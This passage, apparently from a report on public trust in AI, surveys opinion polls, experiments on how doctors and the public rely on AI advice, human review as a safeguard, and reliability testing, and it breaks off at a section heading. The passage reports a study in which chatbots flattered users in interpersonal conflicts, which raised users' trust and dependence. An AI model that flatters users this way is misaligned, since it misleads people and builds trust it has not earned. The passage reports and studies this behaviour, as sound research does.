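Other surveys show a similar division. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), from a commercial polling company, finds that trust in ChatGPT and Gemini rose in nearly every country it tracks and that distrust is concentrated in rich English-speaking countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on several international surveys, including one by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Majorities in most countries say that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. People in Southeast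 Asia are the most optimistic and the most willing to trust their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are less optimistic.

Edelman's *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026) reports that the 2026 Trust Barometer covered 33,938 people in 28 countries, but the publication's AI results come from the smaller October poll. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) uses the larger survey and reports that trust in technology companies fell by 3 points worldwide. Trust in the United States was around 30 points lower than in China, and the gap was wider for AI companies. Jones attributes the rise in China to tight control of information and limits on the press. That may be part of the explanation, but it cannot account for Brazil. People's experience of economic growth, their trust in government and their habits in using rating scales could all contribute, and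 none of these surveys separates their effects.

Differences between AI systems are unlikely to explain the 28-point gap in trust between Brazil and Germany. People in both countries can use ChatGPT, and it would have to be far more accurate in Portuguese than in German to justify a gap that large. At least one of the two publics must be trusting AI for reasons that have little to do with how often it is right.

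### Companies and their products

People often say they trust the companies behind AI less than the information its products give them, but the size of the gap depends on the questions. In a second poll, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 24% of Americans had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. This figure is not directly comparable with the 21% who trust AI's information, because it includes people who answered "some", while the 21% excludes those who trust the information "only some of the time". Including them would raise the figure for information to 70%. The lowest answers also show less trust in the leaders, with 45% having no trust in them at all and 27% saying they can hardly ever trust the information.

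Edelman used the same scale to ask about trust in AI and trust in chief executives to tell the truth about generative AI. In all five countries, fewer people trusted the executives than trusted AI (27% versus 32% in the United States, and 54% versus 67% in Brazil). But in Edelman's larger 2025 survey, more people worldwide trusted the technology sector to do what is right (76%) than trusted AI (49%). Some respondents may not have had AI companies in mind, because the sector also includes companies whose phones and software people have used for decades.

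A user can have good reason to trust a product more than its maker. She can compare some of a chatbot's answers with what she already knows, but she can't check what the company does with her questions. In Pew's survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports Pew's finding that 59% lack confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Even more, 67%, had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

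### How wording changes the answer

Much of the variation between polls comes from differences in what pollsters ask people to trust. When a question is about AI in general, respondents may picture anything from a spam filter to a killer robot. The Center Square's *Most Americans don't trust AI for news* reports a June 2026 poll with a much narrower question, about trust in AI for accurate and unbiased information on politics and current events. The American results below differ partly for this reason.

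| What the question was about | Poll | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information generated by AI | Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 21% trust it most or almost all of the time |
| AI as a technology | Edelman, October 2025 | 32% trust it |
| AI for accurate, unbiased political information | The Center Square, June 2026 | 57% of voters trust it not very much or not at all |
| Leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 24% have a lot of trust or some |
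| Their own employer's use of AI | Edelman, October 2025 | 46% of employees are comfortable with it |

Respondents answered the employer question most favourably. It was about an organisation they knew and about comfort, which is a weaker attitude than trust. A benefits office would therefore learn little from national figures on AI about whether claimants trust its chatbot.

Poll results also depend on which answers respondents can choose. In October 2026, ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the polling firm Ipsos asked whether AI is good or bad for society. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57% said bad and 42% said good. Pew's respondents could also say that the effects would be equally positive and negative, and 31% did, while 40% chose negative, 16% chose positive and 13% were not sure. Pew conducted its poll eight months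 earlier and asked about the next 20 years, which may also have affected the results, but the answer choices help to explain why only the ABC poll found a pessimistic majority.

Answers to even a carefully worded question can be misinterpreted. Quinnipiac asked people to imagine that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. When asked who should read their own scan, 81% chose both, 14% only the human and 3% only the AI. Someone who fully accepted the AI's record could still want both readers because together they can miss fewer tumours, though a computer scientist at Quinnipiac took the result as a sign of distrust. For example, if the AI misses 5 tumours in 100, the doctor misses 10, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only one in 200 when either can flag a tumour. The patient would also have to accept more false alarms.

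### Trust, reliance and cause

None of these questions measures whether AI deserves trust. They also do not measure reliance, because people can rely on a system they distrust. Even questions about use do not always show whether people rely on AI. In the September AP-NORC poll, 21% of Americans had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Someone in the first group might treat the answer as a starting point for further reading, while someone in the second comes much closer to relying on it.

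Surveys disagree even about how many people use chatbots daily. AP-NORC (2026), which asked where people get information, put daily use at 11%, up from 6% in 2024. This may be lower than Pew's 24% because people who write emails or make pictures with a chatbot do not think of it as a source of information.

People who use AI trust it more than those who don't. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that 20% of the public trust news from chatbots. The figure was 44% among users and 17% among non-users, which implies that roughly one in nine respondents were users. The gap has at least two possible explanations. People may learn from experience that chatbots are useful, or those who already trusted chatbots may have been more likely to start using them. If experience explains the whole gap, trust would climb towards 44% once everyone used chatbots, but if prior trust explains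 it, trust would stay at 20%.

Edelman favours experience as an explanation for trust in AI. In each of the four countries for which it gives results, trust was 36 to 45 points higher among people who said generative AI had helped them understand complex ideas than among people who had noticed no effect. But someone who already trusts AI is also more likely to believe its explanations and feel that they helped. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, based on an online survey of 5,154 Americans in July 2026, quotes one of its researchers as saying that using AI seems to increase people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. If she is right, the trust that comes with experience may be partly unwarranted. However, the respondents were not a random sample, and comparing users with non-users does not show whether use or confidence came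 first.

Quinnipiac's two polls are weak evidence against a strong effect of experience on trust. Use rose by 14 points between them. If each new user had become as trusting as existing users, and the gap between users and non-users were the 27 points in the Reuters Institute's figures, overall trust should have risen by about 4 points. It fell by 1 point instead. The evidence is weak because Quinnipiac and the Reuters Institute asked about different things, and because growing pessimism that year could have offset a real effect. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or give some of them access at random and compare them with the rest.

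### Whether low trust is a problem

Some people think low trust keeps the public from benefiting from AI. Richard Edelman (2025), who runs the public relations firm, wrote in *Fortune* that unease about jobs and a poor understanding of the benefits to ordinary consumers were a weakness in the AI boom. In his firm's data, 43% of people in the United States who trust AI welcome its growing use, but only 3% of those who distrust it do. On average across the five countries, 67% of people who trust AI would be comfortable letting it manage their finances in the near future, compared with 11% of those who distrust it.

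Distrust does harm if it makes people turn down help that would have been good. Edelman also found that few people who reject the growing use of AI do so because of a bad experience. Among people who had used generative AI, 18% of those who reject its growing use reported a very bad experience with it, compared with 8% of those who welcome it.

Others think the public is responding sensibly to weak evidence and weak accountability. People do not always notice a wrong answer, so a lack of bad experiences is poor evidence that the answers were good. People also don't need to suffer a failure themselves before becoming cautious, just as Baier's shoppers didn't need to eat the poisoned food. Quinnipiac's March poll found that 76% of Americans think businesses are not open enough about their use of AI, and only 5% believe that the people leading AI's development represent their interests. In September,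 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics who worked on both polls, concluded that the industry needs to give people a reason to welcome AI. When OECD (2026) presented its survey of trust in public institutions, Mathias Cormann, who heads the organisation of mostly rich countries, said that governments should likewise make sure new technology earns people's confidence.

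The American figures fit the obstacle theory poorly for everyday use, which has grown quickly while trust stayed low. The theory fits delegation better, as the answers about managing money suggest. Edelman also asked people who use AI less than once a month why they don't use it more. In the United States, 70% gave reasons that the firm classes as trust issues, which include worries about personal data as well as distrust of the technology, and 55% cited a lack of interest, need or opportunity. In the United Kingdom, however, 60% cited a lack of interest, need or opportunity and 55% cited trust issues, while in Germany the two shares were nearly equal.

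The two sides disagree most about whether raising trust would by itself leave people better off. That depends on which answers people would start to believe. Suppose that claimants now ignore all 1,000 of the benefits chatbot's weekly replies, and that believing a correct one would save them €10 of their time. As before, a wrong routine reply costs €50 and a wrong reply about part-time earnings costs €500. If claimants started to believe the 900 routine replies, they would gain €8,820 from the correct ones and lose €900 on the wrong ones, a net gain of €7,920. If they also believed the 100 earnings replies, they would gain another €700 and lose €15,000. A campaign that persuaded them to trust the chatbot in general would therefore cost them €6,380 a week, even though most of its replies would be correct.

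A trust score doesn't measure whether people believe the right answers, so a rise in it doesn't prove progress. Onora O'Neill's advice to aim for trustworthiness applies here. The four concluding recommendations in Edelman's October report are about spreading AI's benefits, good experiences at work and the influence of peers. These might well make people more enthusiastic, but none concerns how often AI systems are wrong. The benefits office could do more for its claimants by correcting the replies about earnings, or by telling claimants not to rely on them.

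### Nuclear power, genetically modified food and vaccines

People who worry about distrust often point to earlier technologies. Edelman's October report contrasts green energy with genetically modified food. People in its 2024 survey were four times as likely to welcome green energy as to reject it, while the reverse was true of genetically modified food. Major scientific academies have found that approved genetically modified crops are as safe to eat as conventional ones, yet farmers in the European Union grow very few of them. Nuclear power is a stronger example of harmful distrust. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, public opposition helped stop construction of new reactors in several countries, and some of them burned more coal as a result. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, mainly through air pollution.

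These arguments depend on knowing the technology's record. Researchers can compare nuclear power with coal by counting deaths per unit of electricity. A vaccine's maker normally has to test it in randomized trials before regulators license it, and health authorities keep monitoring for side effects afterwards. Someone who distrusts the measles vaccine is rejecting strong evidence, while someone who distrusts a benefits chatbot may have no evidence to reject, because the office running it has never published an error rate. A vaccine's record is also easier to establish because the vaccine has a narrow purpose and a fixed composition, whereas the same AI model may answer questions about housing support, chest pain and divorce, and its developer can replace it overnight.

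Refusing a vaccine also has different consequences from refusing to use AI. Parents who refuse the measles vaccine put other people's babies at risk, which gives health authorities a reason to seek very high uptake. A claimant who phones the office instead of using its chatbot mostly inconveniences herself, unless enough people do the same to lengthen the queue for everyone. Distrust kept genetically modified food off many European shelves, but it has not kept people away from AI.

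Some of that use is hard to avoid. Shoppers in the European Union can use labels to avoid genetically modified food, but two-thirds of Americans who distrust AI told Edelman that generative AI was being forced on them. In China, 85% of those who trust AI agreed. Some people cannot tell whether they are using it. When Pew asked Americans whether they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 60% said they did and 10% were not sure.

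## Experiments on how people use AI advice

People who tell pollsters they trust AI only some of the time may still follow a chatbot's advice every time. Experiments can reveal this because researchers watch what people do with the advice and know which advice is wrong. Most recent experiments use medical questions, where experts can agree on the right answers beforehand.

### Measuring reliance

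In a common design, participants answer a question alone, see the AI system's answer, and then keep or change their own. The system is wrong on some questions, and participants are not told which. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) scores the results with two rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed.

The adoption rate is how often participants who started out wrong switched to the system's answer when it was right. The resistance rate is how often participants who started out right kept their answer when the system was wrong. An ideal user would score 100% on both. A low adoption rate means under-reliance, and a low resistance rate means over-reliance. Neither rate includes cases in which the participant's first answer and the system's answer were both right or both wrong.

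Two hypothetical caseworkers, Anna and Ben, answer the same 100 questions about benefits. Working alone, both get the same 70 right, while their office's chatbot gets 84 right. Anna then copies the chatbot every time, while Ben decides case by case whether to follow it.

| Before the advice | Questions | Anna's final answers | Ben's final answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworker right, chatbot right | 60 | 60 right | 60 right |
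| Caseworker right, chatbot wrong | 10 | 0 right | 8 right |
| Caseworker wrong, chatbot right | 24 | 24 right | 16 right |
| Caseworker wrong, chatbot wrong | 6 | 0 right | 0 right |
| Total | 100 | 84 right | 84 right |

Both caseworkers improve from 70 to 84, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would think them equally good at using the chatbot. But Anna's adoption rate is 100% and her resistance rate is 0%, while Ben's rates are 67% (16 of 24) and 80% (8 of 10). The difference matters when the chatbot gets worse. Suppose a faulty update leaves it getting only 60 questions right, 42 of them among the 70 that the caseworkers can answer alone. Anna's score falls to 60, below the 70 she would get without help. If Ben's two rates stay the same, he scores about 76.

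Few researchers report enough to distinguish Anna from Ben. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in health care, more than 95% of which used accuracy as the primary measure.

In one experiment, 46 doctors from 21 countries who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions before and after using CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines and a textbook and shows the passages behind its answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors adopted CORA's advice in 64.3% of the 171 cases where they were wrong and it was right, and resisted it in 64.6% of the 48 cases where they were right and it was wrong. In these disagreements, they therefore followed CORA more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The experiment had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about each question twice.

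The two rates have limits too. Most people who consult a chatbot have not written down an answer first, and someone who has may be more inclined to defend it. The rates also apply only to questions with a right answer. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that measures of trust, reliance and accuracy often fail to show when AI is useful to clinicians. For example, a doctor might reject a suggested diagnosis but order a valuable test because of it, and neither rate would record the benefit.

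### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors using decision-support software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of the bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

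The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when a suggestion attributed to an AI product was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they misjudged most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The product was fictitious and wrong far more often than a hospital would knowingly accept, so these percentages do not predict how often radiologists make such mistakes at work.

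Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models, even after training in how to question it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

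*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of the doctors looked at the AI recommendations, although doing so was optional. Doctors who received advice containing errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the flawed cases account for the whole gap, the errors lowered the score on each of those cases by about 28 points.

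Both groups had AI advice, so the trial does not show how well the doctors would have done without it. It also had no untrained group. The course may have made the doctors more resistant, even though it did not make them resistant enough.

### Rejecting good advice

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in 2015. In their experiments, participants predicted outcomes such as the success of business students from their applications. A statistical model predicted better than people did. Participants then chose whether to tie a bonus payment to the model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who had made the same mistake.

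Many participants who saw both forecasters still chose the one that was likely to earn them less. Losing confidence after an error can be sensible, especially for a user who has seen only one of a system's answers, but these participants had better information. In 2018 the same three researchers reported a partial remedy. People were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and they predicted better as a result.

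Rejected advice also explains most of the gain that the skin doctors missed with CORA. Based on Chanda and colleagues' figures, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Copying its answer every time would have beaten the doctors' 82.6%. The doctors were right in 31 decisions that CORA got wrong, but they were wrong in 67 that it got right. In 61 of those 67, the doctor kept a wrong answer after seeing CORA's right one. In the other six, the doctor dropped a right answer even though CORA agreed with it.

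That result gives only limited support for copying CORA's answers, because the researchers used only questions for which CORA had classified its sources as sufficient, and each question already included the relevant facts. A doctor in a clinic has to gather those facts and may see cases that the guidelines do not cover. The figures do show that overriding a system can lower accuracy as well as raise it.

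Other trials have found similar shortfalls. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 helped doctors diagnose written cases. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, summarises the result: doctors with access did not do significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. Some doctors may have ignored good advice, and others may have asked poor questions. In a later trial of treatment decisions, GPT-4 improved doctors' scores, but the doctors took longer and did not necessarily outscore GPT-4 alone.

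### Influences on which error people make

The same person can follow bad advice on one occasion and reject good advice on another, so it makes little sense to classify people as gullible or suspicious. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research in which reliance depends on how likely people think the system is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what they stand to gain or lose. People who are tired or short of time may also accept an answer because checking it would take too much effort.

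The part of a system's record that people see affects how reliable they think it is. Radiologists in Dratsch's study received ten good suggestions and then followed bad ones. Participants in Dietvorst's study saw the model make mistakes and then gave up on it, even though it forecast better than the alternative. Claimants using a benefits chatbot are more likely to make the radiologists' error, because a wrong reply looks like another success until they discover the mistake.

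The wording of an answer also affects how much people believe it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's confidence with the confidence that readers took from its text. When a model chooses among answers A, B, C and D, it assigns each a probability, which users normally don't see. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen answer and had the model write an explanation for it. Participants read the question and the explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. In an illustration from the paper, the model's confidence is 46% and the reader's is 95%.

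In experiments with 301 Americans and three models, people tended to overestimate how often the models were right. They also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal probabilities did, which participants did not see. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The questions came from academic tests and trivia quizzes, and the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People could not overestimate a more accurate model by as much, but they might still mistake length for quality.

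AI can also gain trust by agreeing with users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) examines flattering answers about conflicts between people. Participants who received flattery rated themselves about 2.1 points more in the right on the researchers' scale than those who received less flattering replies, and were about 1.4 points less willing to repair the relationship. A second set of estimates in the paper is smaller, at about 1.0 and 0.5 points, but in the same direction.

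The participants also rated the flattering replies as better and said they were more likely to return. Their trust in the model rose by about half a point, although the gain was smaller when the replies sounded more human. Nobody can calculate an adoption rate, because there is no agreed right answer to who was at fault in a quarrel. But the result suggests that an office shouldn't judge its chatbot by user ratings. A claimant who hopes she can take a job without losing her housing support may give a top rating to a chatbot that wrongly tells her she can.

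### Members of the public and medical chatbots

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the question and participants only had to judge the answer. A patient or claimant using a chatbot must also decide what to ask and which facts to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested the whole exchange with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom.

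Each participant read one or two of ten short descriptions of a medical problem, written as if the participant had it. They then named the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally used at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service site.

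When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions, with the control group having 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant one.

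The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, compared with about 95% when given the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out important facts, and those facts came up later in only seven of the 16. Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

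The models also made mistakes. Two participants used very similar words to describe the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A participant who saw only the second reply would have had no sign that it was wrong. Another participant explained a decision by saying that the AI had seemed "pretty confident".

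Bean and colleagues collected these data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. A newer chatbot that asked more questions before answering might recover many of the missing facts, but it might not help people choose among its suggestions. The participants were also paid volunteers with imaginary symptoms, and people in real pain might read more or less carefully. Developers cannot answer these questions by having another model play the patient. When the researchers tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on the different scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

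### Attempts to improve calibration

Researchers have tried to help people tell good advice from bad by changing what appears on the screen. In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations with low, medium or high certainty, then matched the wording to the model's internal probability that its answer was right. When that probability was low, the explanation opened with a statement of uncertainty. Readers' confidence moved closer to the model's probabilities, and readers became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The method works only as well as those probabilities, though. If a model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer, its explanation will still sound confident, and researchers have to test the models to find out how often that happens.

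#### Explanations

How much an AI's explanation helps people seems to depend heavily on its format. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without help or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. Those who saw a step-by-step explanation scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without help, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason, scored only 2.5 points higher than those without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

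When the list's top diagnosis was wrong, the radiologists' answer matched it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for the plain diagnosis and 30% for the step-by-step explanation. This is surprising because the list resembles the way doctors learn to reason and might be expected to keep their minds open. Some of the matches may be coincidences, since the radiologists did not record their own answers first and could have made the same mistake unaided.

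The 12.2-point benefit of step-by-step reasoning is uncertain because the radiologists may have received more accurate advice in that format. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where every format was equally right or wrong, they found no significant effect. They note that this restriction also removed the cases in which help made the most difference.

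In other experiments, explanations helped less. *AI Consilium* describes a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were quicker to defer to an AI system, whether it was right or wrong, when they saw heatmaps colouring the parts of a scan that had influenced it.

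*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports an earlier experiment in which members of the public judged whether claims were true. With no help, people had low confidence in their judgments. With retrieved passages or a model's explanation, people were more confident in both their correct and their wrong judgments, and their confidence in the wrong ones averaged more than 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

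#### Citations

Citations should make an answer easier to check than an explanation does, because the evidence comes from outside the model. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, doctors judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer before deciding on their own final answer. When CORA was right and the doctors had been wrong, they adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought at least one passage supported it, and 34% of the time if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the doctors had been right, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) if they thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer, and in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they thought none did.

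A cited passage can cover the right disease and drug without establishing the answer. Chanda and colleagues conclude that citing such a passage may do more harm than citing nothing, because it makes the answer look verifiable. They also point to research in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's stated trust in answers.

Their own evidence for the harm is weak. It comes from 48 decisions, and the plausible range for the 34.8% figure is 17% to 53%. The doctors also decided which passages were supportive. A doctor who was already starting to doubt her answer might have been more likely both to see a passage as supporting CORA's answer and to switch to that answer, in which case the citation did not cause the switch. To test whether citations cause switching, researchers would have to randomly assign good, irrelevant and contradictory citations to right and wrong answers.

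#### Answering first, and warnings

Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's gives them something to compare it with. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021, along with designs that made people wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation, but people liked the most effective ones least, which is a practical problem for companies that compete for users. In medicine the order may matter less. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. Neither order guaranteed better results than the AI working alone.

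The best direct evidence is for warnings, and comes from a randomized trial similar to the one in Pakistan. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training each assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a percentage, and a red, amber or green light based on the average rating from three other models. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

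That is about half of the 14 points that doctors lost because of flawed advice in the Pakistani trial, though the two trials used different models and are only roughly comparable. The doctors saw the accuracy figure and the lights together, so nobody knows which helped. Results might also be worse outside the experiment, because the researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than errors they would make themselves.

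### Human review as a safeguard

Hospitals, ministries and companies often answer worries about AI errors by promising that a person checks the output. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health-care quality, points out that this assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, which is not always true. The promise therefore needs evidence of how well people do this, just as claims about the model need evidence.

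If caseworkers read every draft reply from the benefits chatbot, the office could truthfully say so however many errors they missed. The chatbot drafts 30 wrong replies a week about part-time earnings. Six would reach claimants if caseworkers caught 80% of the errors. Ten or 11 would if they caught 65%, the rate at which Chanda's doctors resisted wrong answers, and about 20 would if they caught 35%, the doctors' rate when they thought a citation supported the wrong answer.

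None of these rates comes from a benefits office, and the caseworkers' rate could be lower than any of them. The doctors had worked out their own answers before they saw CORA's, whereas a caseworker opens a finished letter. Errors may also be much rarer in the office than in the experiments. Half of the recommendations in the flawed groups of the two ChatGPT trials were wrong, compared with 2% of the chatbot's replies to routine questions. Caseworkers who rarely find an error may not read each letter very closely.

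The office can measure its caseworkers' performance by mixing drafts with known errors into their normal work and stopping any they approve from reaching claimants. The errors should resemble those the model makes, such as an outdated earnings limit cited alongside a real regulation. They should also be about as rare as real errors, which makes the test slow. At an error rate of 2%, the office would need 5,000 drafts to include 100 errors, or about five and a half weeks of routine replies. With 100 errors, it could estimate a catch rate of 65% to within about 9 percentage points. It should also count the correct drafts that caseworkers reject or spoil.

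To learn whether the check is worth keeping, the office could run a second comparison. Caseworkers would answer one random sample of questions with the chatbot's draft and another without it, and the office would compare the scores for both sets with the chatbot's score alone. It should score answers about payment dates and part-time earnings separately, since caseworkers may improve one kind of reply and worsen the other. The office would need to repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model, because caseworkers who have learned to spot the old model's mistakes may miss the new one's.

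## Tests of models and what they show about future failures

An office that knows how many errors its caseworkers catch still needs to know how many the model makes. Developers usually report benchmark scores. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a procedure for marking the answers, and a score of 90% means the model got 90% of that set right. The office needs to predict future failures, such as how many claimants its chatbot will mislead next year. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a score supports such a prediction only alongside evidence about what users will ask and what counts as a failure.

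### Finding faults and measuring how often they matter

Testers may want to find faults so that developers can fix them, or to estimate how often a system will fail in use. Zhao compares the first aim to a driving lesson, in which the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner finds hard, and the second to a driving test. Someone looking for faults in a benefits chatbot would ask about claimants with two jobs, a lodger and a recent divorce. The chatbot might get half of those questions wrong and still serve most claimants well, because few have such complicated circumstances. Many benchmarks also use hard questions to expose faults, so their failure rates do not show how often a system will fail in ordinary use.

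The number of faults in a system is also a poor guide to how often it will fail. In E. N. Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A developer who announces 100 fixes may therefore have barely reduced the number of failures users experience.

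Testers can use difficult questions to estimate reliability if they know how common each kind of question is. Suppose a benefits office tests its chatbot on 500 routine questions and 500 about part-time earnings, and the chatbot gets 10 of the routine questions and 150 of the earnings questions wrong. The raw failure rate is 16%. But only 10% of claimants' questions are about earnings, so the estimate falls to 4.8% when the office weights each result by how often claimants ask that kind of question. Weighting cannot correct for kinds of question that the testers left out.

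### Probability of failure on demand

Engineers call the mix of requests and conditions that a system meets in actual use, with their frequencies, its operational profile. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails on the next request drawn from that profile. To calculate it, take each kind of request x, multiply its share of all requests, P(x), by the chance that the system fails on it, F(x), and add up the results:

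probability of failure on demand = Σ P(x) × F(x)

Safety engineers developed this measure for equipment such as a reactor's shutdown system, where they count only dangerous failures. In Zhao's simplified version, F(x) is either 0 or 1, because conventional software always gives the same response to the same input. A chatbot's answers to the same question can vary, so its F(x) can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

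For the benefits office, the chatbot's probability of failure is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048. If a charity that helps people back into work uses the same chatbot, and half of its clients' questions are about earnings, the probability is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.16, more than three times as high. The model therefore has no single failure rate, because the rate depends on the mix of questions.

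*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds this dependence on use into a statistical method. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one of the paper's reading tests and 55.2% on another. A user whose work was nine-tenths like the first test and one-tenth like the second could expect GPT-4o to succeed about 87% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%. Both mixes are hypothetical, but they show how much a published average can mislead a particular user.

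Reliability here is the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without any failure. If each task fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 4.8%, if a caseworker sends 20 replies without reading them, the chance that all are right is 37%. This calculation suits questions that each start a new conversation, because in a long conversation an early mistake can cause later ones.

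An office can estimate its operational profile from its records, but those records have gaps because some groups of claimants write rarely, privacy rules limit what the office may keep, and people may ask a chatbot things they would never have put in a letter. How a question is written can also affect the answer. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, varied by up to 76 percentage points with the formatting of the same questions. That is an extreme result from an old model, but an office that tests only one tidy version of each question is still not testing the questions as claimants write them.

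### Deciding what counts as a failure

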